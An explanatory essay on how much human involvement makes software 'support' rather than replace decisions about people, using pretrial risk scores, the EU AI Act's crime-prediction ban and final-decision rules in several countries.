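# What it means for AI to support human assessment: thresholds for human involvement in decisions about people

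## How software output enters a decision about a person

Courts, welfare offices, banks and employers use software to help make decisions about individual people. The software uses facts about a person to produce a score, ranking, flag or recommendation, which an official reads before making the decision. This is called decision support, and many laws allow it but restrict decisions that software makes alone. The European Union's rule on predicting crime, for instance, lets AI "support the human assessment" of a case but not replace it.

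Lawmakers and researchers disagree about how much an official must do for software to count as "support" for a decision. The word clearly applies when the official studies the whole file and treats the software's score as one item among many. It is much less clear whether the word applies when the official signs every recommendation unread, and most real cases fall between these extremes.

Criminal justice has the most closely studied cases because judges have used risk assessment tools in bail, sentencing and parole hearings for years. These tools are formulas or models that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or come to harm. Lawyers call this profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate or predict something about someone from personal data.

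### From a record to a score

Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in the days after an arrest to help decide whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. It estimates whether the person will miss a court date, whether police will arrest them again before the case ends, and whether that arrest will be for a violent offense. Its developers drew on about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to find which facts best predicted these outcomes, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that advises courts on the tool. Four US states use the PSA statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it too.

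The tool uses nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and past missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. Each factor carries a fixed number of points, which anyone can look up and add by hand. Other tools are less open. COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts reoffending, also draws on family, work or schooling, housing and substance use. The R Street Institute (2023), a US think tank, notes that the maker of COMPAS keeps the specific factors secret.

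Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions use the term "AI" broadly, for any recommendation that an algorithm derives from data, so it can cover a points table. The question of what the official does with the output is the same whether it comes from a points table or a neural network.

A hypothetical case shows how the arithmetic works, using point values from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a bicycle. He already has a charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he has missed two court dates in the past two years.

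| Fact in the record | Points toward missing court | Points toward a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Two missed court dates in two years | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 of 7 | 8 of 13 |
| Final score | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

On the third scale he collects two points, and the violence flag needs four, so the tool raises no flag.

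A score of 5 out of 6 places the man in a group and indicates how people with similar records behaved, which is far from certainty about what he will do. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, checked the tool against 7,077 closed cases in that Oregon county. Among people with his score for missing court, 43.6% missed at least one date, compared with 14.5% in the lowest group. The score therefore separates people to a useful degree, but more than half of those in his group came to every hearing. Lovins and Magnuson also found that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

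The same risk score can also correspond to different appearance rates in different places. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that in two New Mexico court districts, 48.5% of felony defendants in the highest-risk group for missing court made their appearances. In Multnomah County, the figure for that risk group was about 57%.

### From a score to a recommendation

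The PSA's formula produces only scores. Local officials turn them into recommendations by writing a grid that matches each pair of scores to an outcome. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes how judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and jail staff meet and choose a release level for every box, weighing the likely failure rates against the supervision the county can afford. A printout that tells a judge "recommended: cash bail" combines the score's prediction with a local policy choice about how much restriction each level of risk justifies.

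Counties make that choice differently. In Multnomah County, the grid only sets how closely officers will monitor a person the judge has already decided to release, from no contact to weekly phone calls with a possible monthly visit. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the PSA with an older type of grid that recommended either cash bail or release without payment. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now urges courts to drop the older design and keep money bail and detention out of any grid, partly because the evidence does not show that money bail improves court attendance or public safety. The Dane County design is still more useful for understanding human involvement, because its recommendation bears directly on whether a person goes home and researchers recorded what the judge did with it.

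### From a recommendation to a decision

Suppose the man accused of stealing the bicycle comes before a judge in a county that uses the older grid. The grid classes his scores as high risk and recommends cash bail. The judge can follow the recommendation, which means the man must deposit money with the court before he leaves jail, or release him on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return.

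The judge has more information than the printout. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report that the judge in Dane County also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, whatever the defense lawyer could report about the person's home, job and family, and sometimes further details from the prosecutor. The judge was free to accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. In the invented hearing, the case file shows that the man lives with his mother and recently started a job, neither of which the formula uses. His lawyer says that he missed both court dates because he was in the hospital, but the points table counts missed dates regardless of the reason.

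The judge can make two kinds of error. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a new offense. False negatives become visible when they happen, but false positives mostly stay hidden, because once the judge has required cash bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem. It is one reason it is so hard to establish whether a tool, or the judge who uses it, performs well.

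If the judge chooses a signature bond, the decision is an override, meaning that it departs from the system's recommendation. Overrides are common in some courts. In the interim data from Dane County, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and departed from it in 232, or about 24%. The judge was more lenient in 162 of those cases and harsher in 70.

Most of the agreement in the remaining 76% of cases would have occurred without the recommendation. In the trial's control group of another 943 cases, clerks calculated a recommendation but did not show it to the judge, who still made the matching decision about 70% of the time because the judge and the formula used much the same criminal record. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that showing the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. An agreement rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a person is deferring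 to the software or thinking for themselves.

### Gates and switches

Writers on AI policy often describe the official's position in terms of a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common version, in which a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The terms are handy, but writers use them so loosely that the same phrase can cover a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

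*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the image with a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person.

- If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate.
- If a decision comes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop. This role resembles a switch.

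The judge in the bicycle case is a gate, because the man gets no bail order until the judge makes one. If the recommendation instead took effect at noon unless the judge objected, the judge would be a switch, even with the same printout, file and power to refuse. If the judge did nothing, the case would wait under the original rule, but the man would owe cash bail under the new one. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels treats this change as just another small step. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time.

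Under this test, a person can be a gate without thinking about the decision, because being a gate depends only on how the procedure works. Suppose the court's software shows the recommendation with an "approve" button, and the order issues only when the judge clicks it. The judge is a gate even if they click out of habit without opening the file, because there is no order without the click.

Approving recommendations without assessing them is called rubber-stamping, and having a gate does not prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case approval tends to become rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. Baum and Laux argue that a switch who is properly prepared and has real power to intervene can protect people better than a gate who approves cases without assessing them. They classify the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act as a switch role.

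How a person can affect a bail decision depends on which process they take part in and when they act. The judge is a gate for the bail order but has no part in producing the score, which court staff calculate from the records before the hearing. A person serving as a switch can intervene in a decision before it takes effect, review past decisions at intervals and adjust the system, or set limits in advance. Only the first can change the outcome for the defendant now in court. The officials who revise a county's grid each year have a good deal of influence over bail, but only over future defendants as a group.

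### Judgments formed with a system and through it

Baum and Laux add a second distinction, based on how the person arrives at a judgment, because two judges can both be gates and still use the printout differently. In a "complementary" arrangement, the person reasons separately from the system, and that reasoning is combined with the system's output at the end. In a "hybrid" arrangement, the person reasons about the case using the system's picture of it. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by other means.

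Their clearest hybrid case is a surgeon whose headset overlays AI-labeled tissue boundaries on the patient's body. Without the overlay, the surgeon could not see those boundaries or judge where to cut. A judge with a risk score is one of their complementary cases, since the judge weighs the score alongside legal reasoning, impressions of the case and knowledge that the tool lacks. Both distinctions can apply to the same person. A hospital doctor who can overrule an automated warning system is a switch, but after years of working with its alerts, that doctor may also have learned to recognize danger by the system's criteria.

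The classification of the judge seems right as a description of what a judge can do, but less certain as a description of what judges actually do. A judge who reads "high risk" before opening the file may doubt a hospital story that the same judge would have found convincing without seeing the score. That judge could still have reached the same conclusion without the tool, so the arrangement passes the test for independence even though the score strongly influenced the conclusion. Baum and Laux accept that the line is a matter of degree and that where a given case falls is an empirical question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgment by shifting their attention and confidence.

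The best-known form of this influence is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether the person has to answer for the result. Automation bias differs from rubber-stamping, although both may lead to the same order for cash bail. A judge with automation bias considers the hospital stay but gives it too little weight because it conflicts with the printout, whereas a judge who rubber-stamps never considers it.

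### Six views of what the judge must do

The six main views differ on what would make the judge's involvement adequate. One is that people must first have facts of their own, and another is that a person must make the final decision. A third is that a person must take a meaningful part in each case, and a fourth is that the software's output must not settle the outcome. The fifth is that an overseer must be able to catch and correct errors. The sixth is that human oversight cannot justify a flawed system at all.

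## The view that people must first have facts of their own

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime, but exempts tools that "support the human assessment" when that assessment rests on facts about what the person did. On this view, an official needs grounds of their own before a prediction can count as support. If the official has only a score, there is no assessment for the software to support, even if the official alone signs the order.

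The ban took effect in February 2025 and is still in force after lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, according to the *AI Act* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains the ban most fully, but it is non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the ban covers

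Three conditions must all hold before the ban applies:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offense.
3. The prediction rests solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

The first condition makes the companies that sell these tools responsible, as well as the authorities that use them. The second excludes predictions about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, and about minor administrative offenses. A map can still become part of a banned tool. If police use the crime rate of someone's street in a prediction about that person, the Commission treats the tool as one that predicts individual behavior.

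Most disputes will probably be about the third condition. A risk assessment tool profiles people even if it works only from their criminal records. Recital 42, the introductory passage that explains the ban's purpose, lists examples of characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Its principle is that authorities should judge people on their actual behavior, not on behavior that software predicts from a profile. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, connects this principle to the presumption of innocence.

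The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided that the assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". A person must therefore make the assessment, and it must have a factual basis before the software adds anything. The first requirement would be enough if the rule were only about who decides. The second concerns the person's grounds and the order in which they reason.

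### Grounds that come before the score

In the Commission's typical case, police already have a reasonable suspicion. An officer will then normally have assessed the person from verifiable facts, and the prediction adds to an inquiry that began without it.

A tool can also fall outside the ban without fitting the exemption, because the ban covers only predictions that rest "solely" on profiling or personal characteristics. The Commission requires any other elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that adding just any item to the file is not enough to avoid the ban. It suggests that facts established in advance are the most likely to qualify. Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts", as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so the term's meaning depends largely on the Commission's examples.

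In one example, a national tax authority runs software over every taxpayer's return to look for possible tax crimes. The software builds profiles from dual nationality, place of birth, number of children and inferred data that nobody can easily check, then selects returns for further investigation. The Commission considers this normally prohibited, because the authority has no reasonable suspicion or other verifiable fact about any particular taxpayer. Human investigators would presumably study each selected return before anyone faced charges, but that does not make the tool permissible, because they had no such facts when the software chose whom to investigate.

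Another example is a police tool that scores children and adolescents for their risk of violent and property crime. It bases the scores on their relationships, so a child can get a higher score because a brother or friend has a higher score. The Commission describes the scores without referring to anything the child has done. Police then register the children, carry out extra inspections and refer them to youth care services. Although people take all of these steps, the Commission still thinks the ban is likely to apply.

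The Commission contrasts these tools with a police investigation into a possible armed robbery. Officers suspect two people, partly because they can verify that both took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. Software then combines crime predictions for particular places with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles. The Commission allows this because the officers' suspicion already rests on the suspects' conduct. If the officers had used the predictions and plate records to pick two drivers from all the city's traffic, the suspicion would have come from the software.

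The Commission distinguishes AI that supports a human assessment from AI that makes the risk assessment itself. Read literally, this distinction does not fit the Commission's own examples, since several of the permitted tools calculate a person's risk. A better test is what the official would still have if the software were switched off. The robbery detectives would still have two suspects and a reason to suspect them, while the tax investigators would have returns but no reason to open one before another.

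One example is hard to reconcile with the word "already". An AI system monitors a crowd and classifies someone's behavior as a sign that they are preparing a crime, and a person reviews the classification before anyone acts. The software's output comes first, but the Commission still treats the case as permitted because the classification concerns threatening behavior and a human meaningfully assesses it. Perhaps the order matters less when the software flags conduct that a reviewer can examine directly. An officer can see what the person did in the footage, whereas a taxpayer's dual nationality gives a tax official no evidence of a crime to examine.

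### What the Court required for air passengers

For guidance on human assessment, the Commission refers to *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about screening air travelers. Under an EU directive, airlines pass booking data to national authorities, which check it automatically for possible links to terrorism and other serious crime. The directive already required a person to review each hit, or "positive match", individually by non-automated means, as the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

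The Court cited Commission figures in which five out of six people flagged were false matches, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A reviewer who confirmed every match would have been wrong about most of the people flagged.

The Court let the screening continue but limited the authorities' powers to what is strictly necessary, as its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains. It also set conditions for the human review:

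- Officers must use objective criteria to judge whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and must make sure that the results do not discriminate.
- Governments must set those criteria out clearly and precisely enough for officers to verify a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment.
- When authorities screen travelers against pre-set criteria, they may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review, as IEU Monitoring reports.

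The Court warned that it may be impossible to work out why an opaque program produced a match, which could deprive the traveler of an effective legal remedy. A reviewer who could not check the program's reasons would have to find facts of their own or trust the match.

The judgment therefore supports only part of the view. It requires officers to have grounds beyond the match, but it lets them look for those grounds afterward, because the automated check comes first. It also interprets a different law, and the Commission says only that the judgment "may" be relevant to the AI Act. Someone who thinks the order of reasoning matters has to rely on the word "already" in Article 5(1)(d).

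### Tools for people already accused or convicted

The examples closest to a bail hearing concern people the police or courts are already dealing with. The first three settings in the table come from the 2025 guidelines on the ban. The others come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which covers tools that are legal under the Act but subject to extra duties.

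| Setting | What officials already have | What the tool draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial detention hearing | An accusation of a serious offense | Criminal histories from similar cases, age group, social behavior, income, employment |
| Early release from prison | Past offenses and behavior relevant to rehabilitation | A profile or an assessment of personality traits |
| Supervision of a sentence outside prison | Past offending and facts such as compliance with release conditions | The same facts, psychological assessments, advice from community services |
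| Police processing of detained young suspects | The detention and the facts behind it | No factors listed |
| Probation officers' assessments for parole | A conviction | Criminal record, behavior and progress in custody, other supervision records |
| Prison assessments of reoffending | A conviction, or detention on suspicion | Criminal record, violence in prison, or socio-economic data |

The example of the young suspects shows that who takes the final decision has little effect on a tool's legal status. Police use a score for the likelihood of reoffending when they process a detained young person. The competent authorities weigh the score alongside other information and make the decision themselves. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk, because adding a person does not change what a system is for. The Commission says the tool falls outside the ban because the assessment takes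 place after detention, when there are verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Criminal courts count as law enforcement authorities for this part of the Act, so the same category covers a judge's risk assessment tool. These examples could still change because the guidelines are a draft, which the European Commission published on May 19, 2026. Comments closed on July 23, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. There was no sign of a final version by early December.

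### Whether a past offense can support a forecast

The exemption covers assessments of a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity, which most naturally means something the person has done or is doing. But in all six settings in the table, officials want to know what the person will do next. A conviction is good evidence that someone committed a crime, but much weaker evidence that they will commit another.

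Suppose two prisoners are serving the same sentence for the same kind of burglary, and a tool rates one as low risk and the other as high risk. Their convictions give officials a reason to run the tool but cannot explain the different ratings, because both men were convicted of the same kind of offense. The difference has to come from other information in their profiles, such as their ages, earlier records or work histories.

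Part of the difficulty is that Article 5(1)(d) refers to "a criminal activity" twice without stating that both references are to the same activity. In one passage the Commission paraphrases the rule more strictly, as requiring facts linked to "that activity", and the Future of Privacy Forum similarly writes of "the criminal activity at hand". On the strict reading, an old burglary conviction could not exempt a forecast of a new burglary. On the looser reading, any conviction would be enough, and officials could use AI to make predictions about someone for decades after a single offense.

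The Commission's draft seems to favor the looser reading. It describes software that looks for possible suspects after a child goes missing by examining nearby people on a sex offenders' register, their movements, and the types of children they abused before. The Commission places this outside the ban where past criminal behavior "and other verifiable facts" support the assessment. The earlier crimes are matters of record, but they do not link anyone on the register to this disappearance, so a great deal depends on what the other facts are.

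The detention tool raises a separate problem, because its developers trained it on income and employment as well as criminal history. Income and employment are not facts directly linked to a crime, and the recital lists level of debt among the characteristics that cannot justify a prediction on their own. If the tool associates unemployment with reoffending, an unemployed defendant could receive a higher score than an employed one facing the same charge and the same evidence. The Commission can fairly answer that "solely" limits the ban to cases where such characteristics stand alone, but the example sets no limit on how heavily a score may depend on income once there is a charge.

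The PSA, the points table in the bail example, avoids this problem because it uses no information about income or work, but it would face another. The Commission's draft leaves tools that rely solely on past criminal behavior out of this high-risk category, yet one of the draft's prison examples can apparently use a criminal record alone. The ban does not mention past criminal behavior separately, but an automated prediction from someone's record is still profiling. A tool like the PSA would therefore be in a stronger legal position if the judge brought their own facts to the hearing.

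The best reply to these objections is that courts have to make forecasts even without software. A judge at a detention hearing must consider whether the accused will commit another offense, flee or obstruct the investigation. The Commission also notes that EU law requires an assessment of the danger of reoffending for people prosecuted for or convicted of child sexual abuse. Software may make these forecasts more accurate.

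According to this reply, the ban guards against a different harm, that of the state starting to treat someone as a likely criminal because they resemble criminals. A conviction or a well-founded charge gives officials a legitimate reason to consider what that person might do in the future, and it concerns the person's own conduct, unlike a nationality or a brother's risk score. The requirement of prior facts then limits whose behavior officials may predict, and other rules have to govern how they use the prediction.

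This is a good argument for allowing the tools, but it does not show that every forecast about an accused person supports a human assessment. An accusation is the reason for a hearing, but it may be weak evidence of whether the defendant will offend again. On the Commission's reading, an established offense therefore seems enough to keep a tool outside the ban, but not enough to make its forecast "support" in the ordinary sense. To be supported in that sense, the official also needs facts that bear on the forecast. The early-release example comes closer to meeting this condition than the detention example, because the official considers how the prisoner has behaved since the offense.

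The facts can also be weaker than they look. Anyone can confirm that a detention happened, but the police decided to make it. If officers had solid grounds, those grounds are the facts that matter. If they did not, and the detention alone counts, the police can create the condition for using the tool by detaining someone. In a related point about air passengers, EDRi questions whether any police database can be free of discrimination, given how policing works. An official who checks a score against such records may only be consulting another product of the same policing.

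### Enforcement so far

No authority or court seems to have tested these readings yet. The Act's penalty rules have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. But as of early December 2026, no enforcement case over the ban on crime prediction appears to have become public, and the Court of Justice is not known to have ruled on the exemption.

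Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that the country had completed its first inspections under the Act's list of prohibited practices. Those inspections do not show how the ban on crime prediction in Article 5(1)(d) is enforced, because the agency's guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*, assigns that provision to the Danish data protection authority instead.

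The Commission relies on the Act's high-risk rules (Articles 14 and 26) to make sure that trained people with real authority oversee law enforcement tools that fall within the exemption. According to the European Parliament's timeline, those rules will not apply to such tools until December 2, 2027. Until then, a police force can use the exemption without those duties, although other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

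### What the view demands of a bail hearing

EU law does not govern an American county court, but the same reasoning can apply to the man accused of stealing a bicycle. The ban concerns predictions of crime, so his PSA score for missing court would fall outside it unless missing court is a criminal offense. His score for a new arrest is much closer to what the ban covers.

On the looser reading, the hearing meets the standard if the file contains a police officer's sworn account of the theft, since the account links the man to a specific crime and existed before the judge saw any score. The judge could read the score before the account, or never read the account, because "already" would describe what is in the file rather than what the judge has considered.

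On the stricter reading, the judge must first have facts of their own, because the tool is supposed to support the judge's assessment. Someone else's suspicion at the time of arrest would not be enough. A court could meet this standard by having the clerk hold back the printout until the judge has read the account, heard the lawyers and noted the facts that matter. The judge could still follow the recommendation afterward. This would take extra time in a busy court, and the judge's first impression could also be wrong, but the court would at least have a record of what the judge knew before seeing the score.

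Those notes would need to cover more than the bicycle. The judge has to decide whether the man will return to court and stay out of trouble without cash bail, and the evidence of the theft is little help in predicting either. It would be more useful to know whether hospital records confirm his reason for missing two court dates, what the pending charge involves, and whether he really has a job and a home with his mother. If the records show that he was in the hospital on both dates, the judge has a reason to give less weight to the points he received for missing them. A judge who knows only that police arrested him for theft has to rely entirely on the printout for the forecast.

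## The view that a person must take the final decision

On the simplest view, AI may inform a decision about someone as long as an official with legal authority makes it. It does not matter what the official knew before reading the AI's score or how heavily the score counted. The official must be what Baum and Laux call a gate, someone who has to approve the decision before it takes effect, because a judge who merely fails to object to an order has hardly made it.

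### Four versions of the rule

Virginia has put the rule into a statute. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) applies to any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions, which probably includes a points table like the PSA. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Rules for Generative AI Use* (2024) give the statute's effective date as July 1, 2025, and repeat its main provisions for people who work in the state's courts.

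In China, this view is court policy. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bar AI from replacing the judge in any decision, however far the technology advances. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford classes the document as guidance and notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. The court is preparing more detailed opinions. Its *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) reports that it held two meetings in November 2026 to discuss a draft on AI-assisted trials. Some lower courts are already piloting software for these trials.

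Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, updated its 2020 rules on AI with *Resolução nº 615* (2025). A council member who supervised the writing of the new rules promised that nobody would be "judged by a robot". The rules let judges use generative AI to draft their rulings, but Itabira Online, a Brazilian news site, reports that the judge must interpret, check and revise such a draft and remains fully responsible for the result.

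India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on the use of AI in all the country's courts and tribunals on June 3, 2026. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the main provisions. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in late November.

| Place and status | Acts reserved to a person | What else the person must do |
|---|---|---|
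| Virginia, statute in force | Decisions on pretrial detention or release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation | Nothing specified |
| China, guidance in force | All judicial decisions | Treat AI output as reference material only |
| Brazil, resolution in force | The ruling, although AI may write the draft | Interpret, check and revise the draft |
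| India, draft | Judgments, orders, sentencing, findings of fact or law, and the credibility of witnesses | Avoid relying solely on AI output |

Virginia's list starts after arrest, so it does not cover how police choose whom to investigate, which was the main concern of the EU's ban. India's draft may go further than the other three. One provision forbids courts to reach an outcome through an algorithm "alone", which would leave a judge free to read a risk score. But Regulation 20 forbids any use of AI to reach judgments or sentences and, read strictly, could exclude the score too. Sahdev (2026), in the newspaper column *Supreme Court AI rules*, reads the draft as banning opaque risk-scoring algorithms and the use of AI to decide bail eligibility. On that reading, the draft reserves the decision to a judge and also removes the decision support.

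Virginia's legislators considered stricter rules than they enacted. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), as Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it, required a qualified person to review and approve each AI recommendation before anyone used it, and to record the recommendation and the reason for accepting, changing or rejecting it. A House committee replaced this with a shorter substitute bill, which dropped the record of reasons but stated that an AI output could not be the "sole basis" for a decision. That limit is close to the one Wisconsin's Supreme Court set for risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The enacted statute includes neither the record of reasons nor the "sole basis" limit. It requires that the official make the decision and that a human be involved, and it preserves any right the defense already had to object to the AI output.

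WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) reports that Hayes told a local radio station the aim was to prevent "over-reliance" on AI tools. The statute does little to achieve that aim, because a judge can follow the software in every case for a year and still comply with the statute, as long as the judge makes each order.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The practical case for the rule starts with accountability. Researchers choose the factors behind a bail recommendation, local officials write the grid, and court staff add up the points. If the recommendation took effect automatically, each of them could truthfully deny having decided to jail a particular defendant. The rule makes one person, the judge, responsible. An appeals court can reverse the judge's decision, a disciplinary body can investigate it, and in many US states voters can remove the judge from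 office. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, likewise told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

A named judge can also give reasons, which the defendant can challenge. If the judge explains that the man accused of stealing a bicycle must post cash bail because he missed two court dates, his lawyer can produce records showing that he was in hospital on those days. The lawyer has less to argue with if the only explanation is a score of 5 out of 6, because the points may be correct under the formula but still misleading about the man.

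The rule is also easy to check. An inspector applying Virginia's rule mostly needs to know who issued the order and whether that person had the authority, whereas officials applying the EU exemption have to work out what counts as an objective and verifiable fact. Being easy to check matters more as courts use AI in more cases. Judges in Shenzhen have used an AI system in more than 600,000 cases since June 2024 while remaining responsible for the outcomes, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). No inspector could reconstruct how carefully a judge considered each case, but the court can at least establish who decided it.

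### Judging as a human task

Accountability is a reason to have a person in charge, whether or not that person judges any better than a machine. Some judges and legal scholars consider that comparison irrelevant because they think only people should judge people.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that AI cannot empathize with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". In his view, a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses are part of judging, so a court should check AI-generated material for moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. He does not object to judges using AI to get through the paperwork in a large fraud case. Scottish Legal News summarizes his June 2026 article in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

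Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, reached a similar conclusion after he had AI rewrite his favorite poem as lyrics in the style of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. He found conscious experience missing, and he fears that its absence could make the law "inhuman" (Neilson, 2026, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*).

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that we must decide what good judging is before we can tell whether AI improves it. She bases her own ideal on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's "poetic justice", under which a judge needs some inherently human virtues as well as legal knowledge, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026).

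Eric Alston and William Lehr rely less on the judge's character. They argue that judgment cannot be reduced to computation when legal rules rest on values that people still dispute and renegotiate. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) lists three kinds of such cases: those involving facts the law does not provide for, those where everyone agrees on the facts but the legal standard is too imprecise to settle the result, and those where the judge must weigh considerations that have no common measure.

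Zoe McCallum takes the opposite side in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, as summarized by Downes (2026). McCallum argues that AI understands the law completely, that its judgments do not vary with the time of day, and that although it may be biased, people are far more so. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, accepts much of this but replies that human judges can sense differences between cases that they could not name or explain.

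Downes's reply depends on what AI can do, so better AI would weaken it. Better AI would also weaken Sumption's point about empathy, if we want empathetic judges because they notice more. It would not resolve Quinlan's worry, because a system could write a perfect sentencing speech and still have no experience of what losing one's freedom is like. Greater accuracy would not weaken Alston and Lehr's argument either. If the law does not yet contain an answer, the software has nothing to be accurate about, and someone has to choose an answer on the community's behalf.

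A bail decision is partly a forecast and partly a choice of this second kind. Whether the man will come to court is a factual matter, and a formula might predict it better than a judge. How much risk justifies keeping a man in jail before any court has convicted him is a disputed question of values. The human-task argument is much more convincing about the choice than about the forecast.

The argument for this view also calls for more than the rule requires. If a defendant is entitled to a judge who can empathize, a judge who signs the order without reading the file does not meet that entitlement. That judge also hasn't chosen between competing values, because the officials who wrote the grid did so months earlier. Anyone who accepts Sumption's or Smuha's reasons should therefore want the judge to assess the case as well as sign the order.

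### Whether people accept rulings made with AI

Sumption also predicts that people will be less willing to accept a ruling against them if it seems to come from a machine. Researchers can test this prediction. If it is correct, courts have a reason to keep human judges even where software would decide equally well, because courts depend on losing parties to comply.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the third no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

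| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations clearly increased trust. The researchers attribute most of the gain to participants' sense that the court was treating them respectfully, which accounted for between 61% and 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Even so, confidence in the process's reliability rose only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and emotional confidence stayed below it.

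The study does not test Sumption's prediction, because all three groups imagined a ruling that involved AI. A test would need another group that received the same bad news from a judge working alone. The participants also only imagined losing, and someone who faces jail may react differently.

The drop in the intention to appeal is harder to interpret than the rise in trust. It is welcome if the ruling was right, but if the ruling was wrong, a reassuring explanation may discourage the defendant from appealing, which is how the judge is held to account. A court could also explain its software clearly and respectfully in a case that the judge had barely looked at, and nothing in these results suggests that people would notice.

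### What a signature leaves out

The main objection to the final-decision rule is that a signature does not show whether the person who signed assessed the case. A judge who studies the file and agrees with the software signs the same order as one who never opened it. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, describes a scale from AI that assists a judge to AI that replaces one, along which the human contribution to the decision and its reasons gradually shrinks. The rule excludes only the far end of that scale, where a person contributes nothing.

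Defenders of the rule can reply that judges sign an order knowing that others may hold them responsible for it, and that where judges must also give written reasons, they have to think about the case to write them. On this account, the law does not need to inspect a judge's thinking, because judges already have good reason to consider the case.

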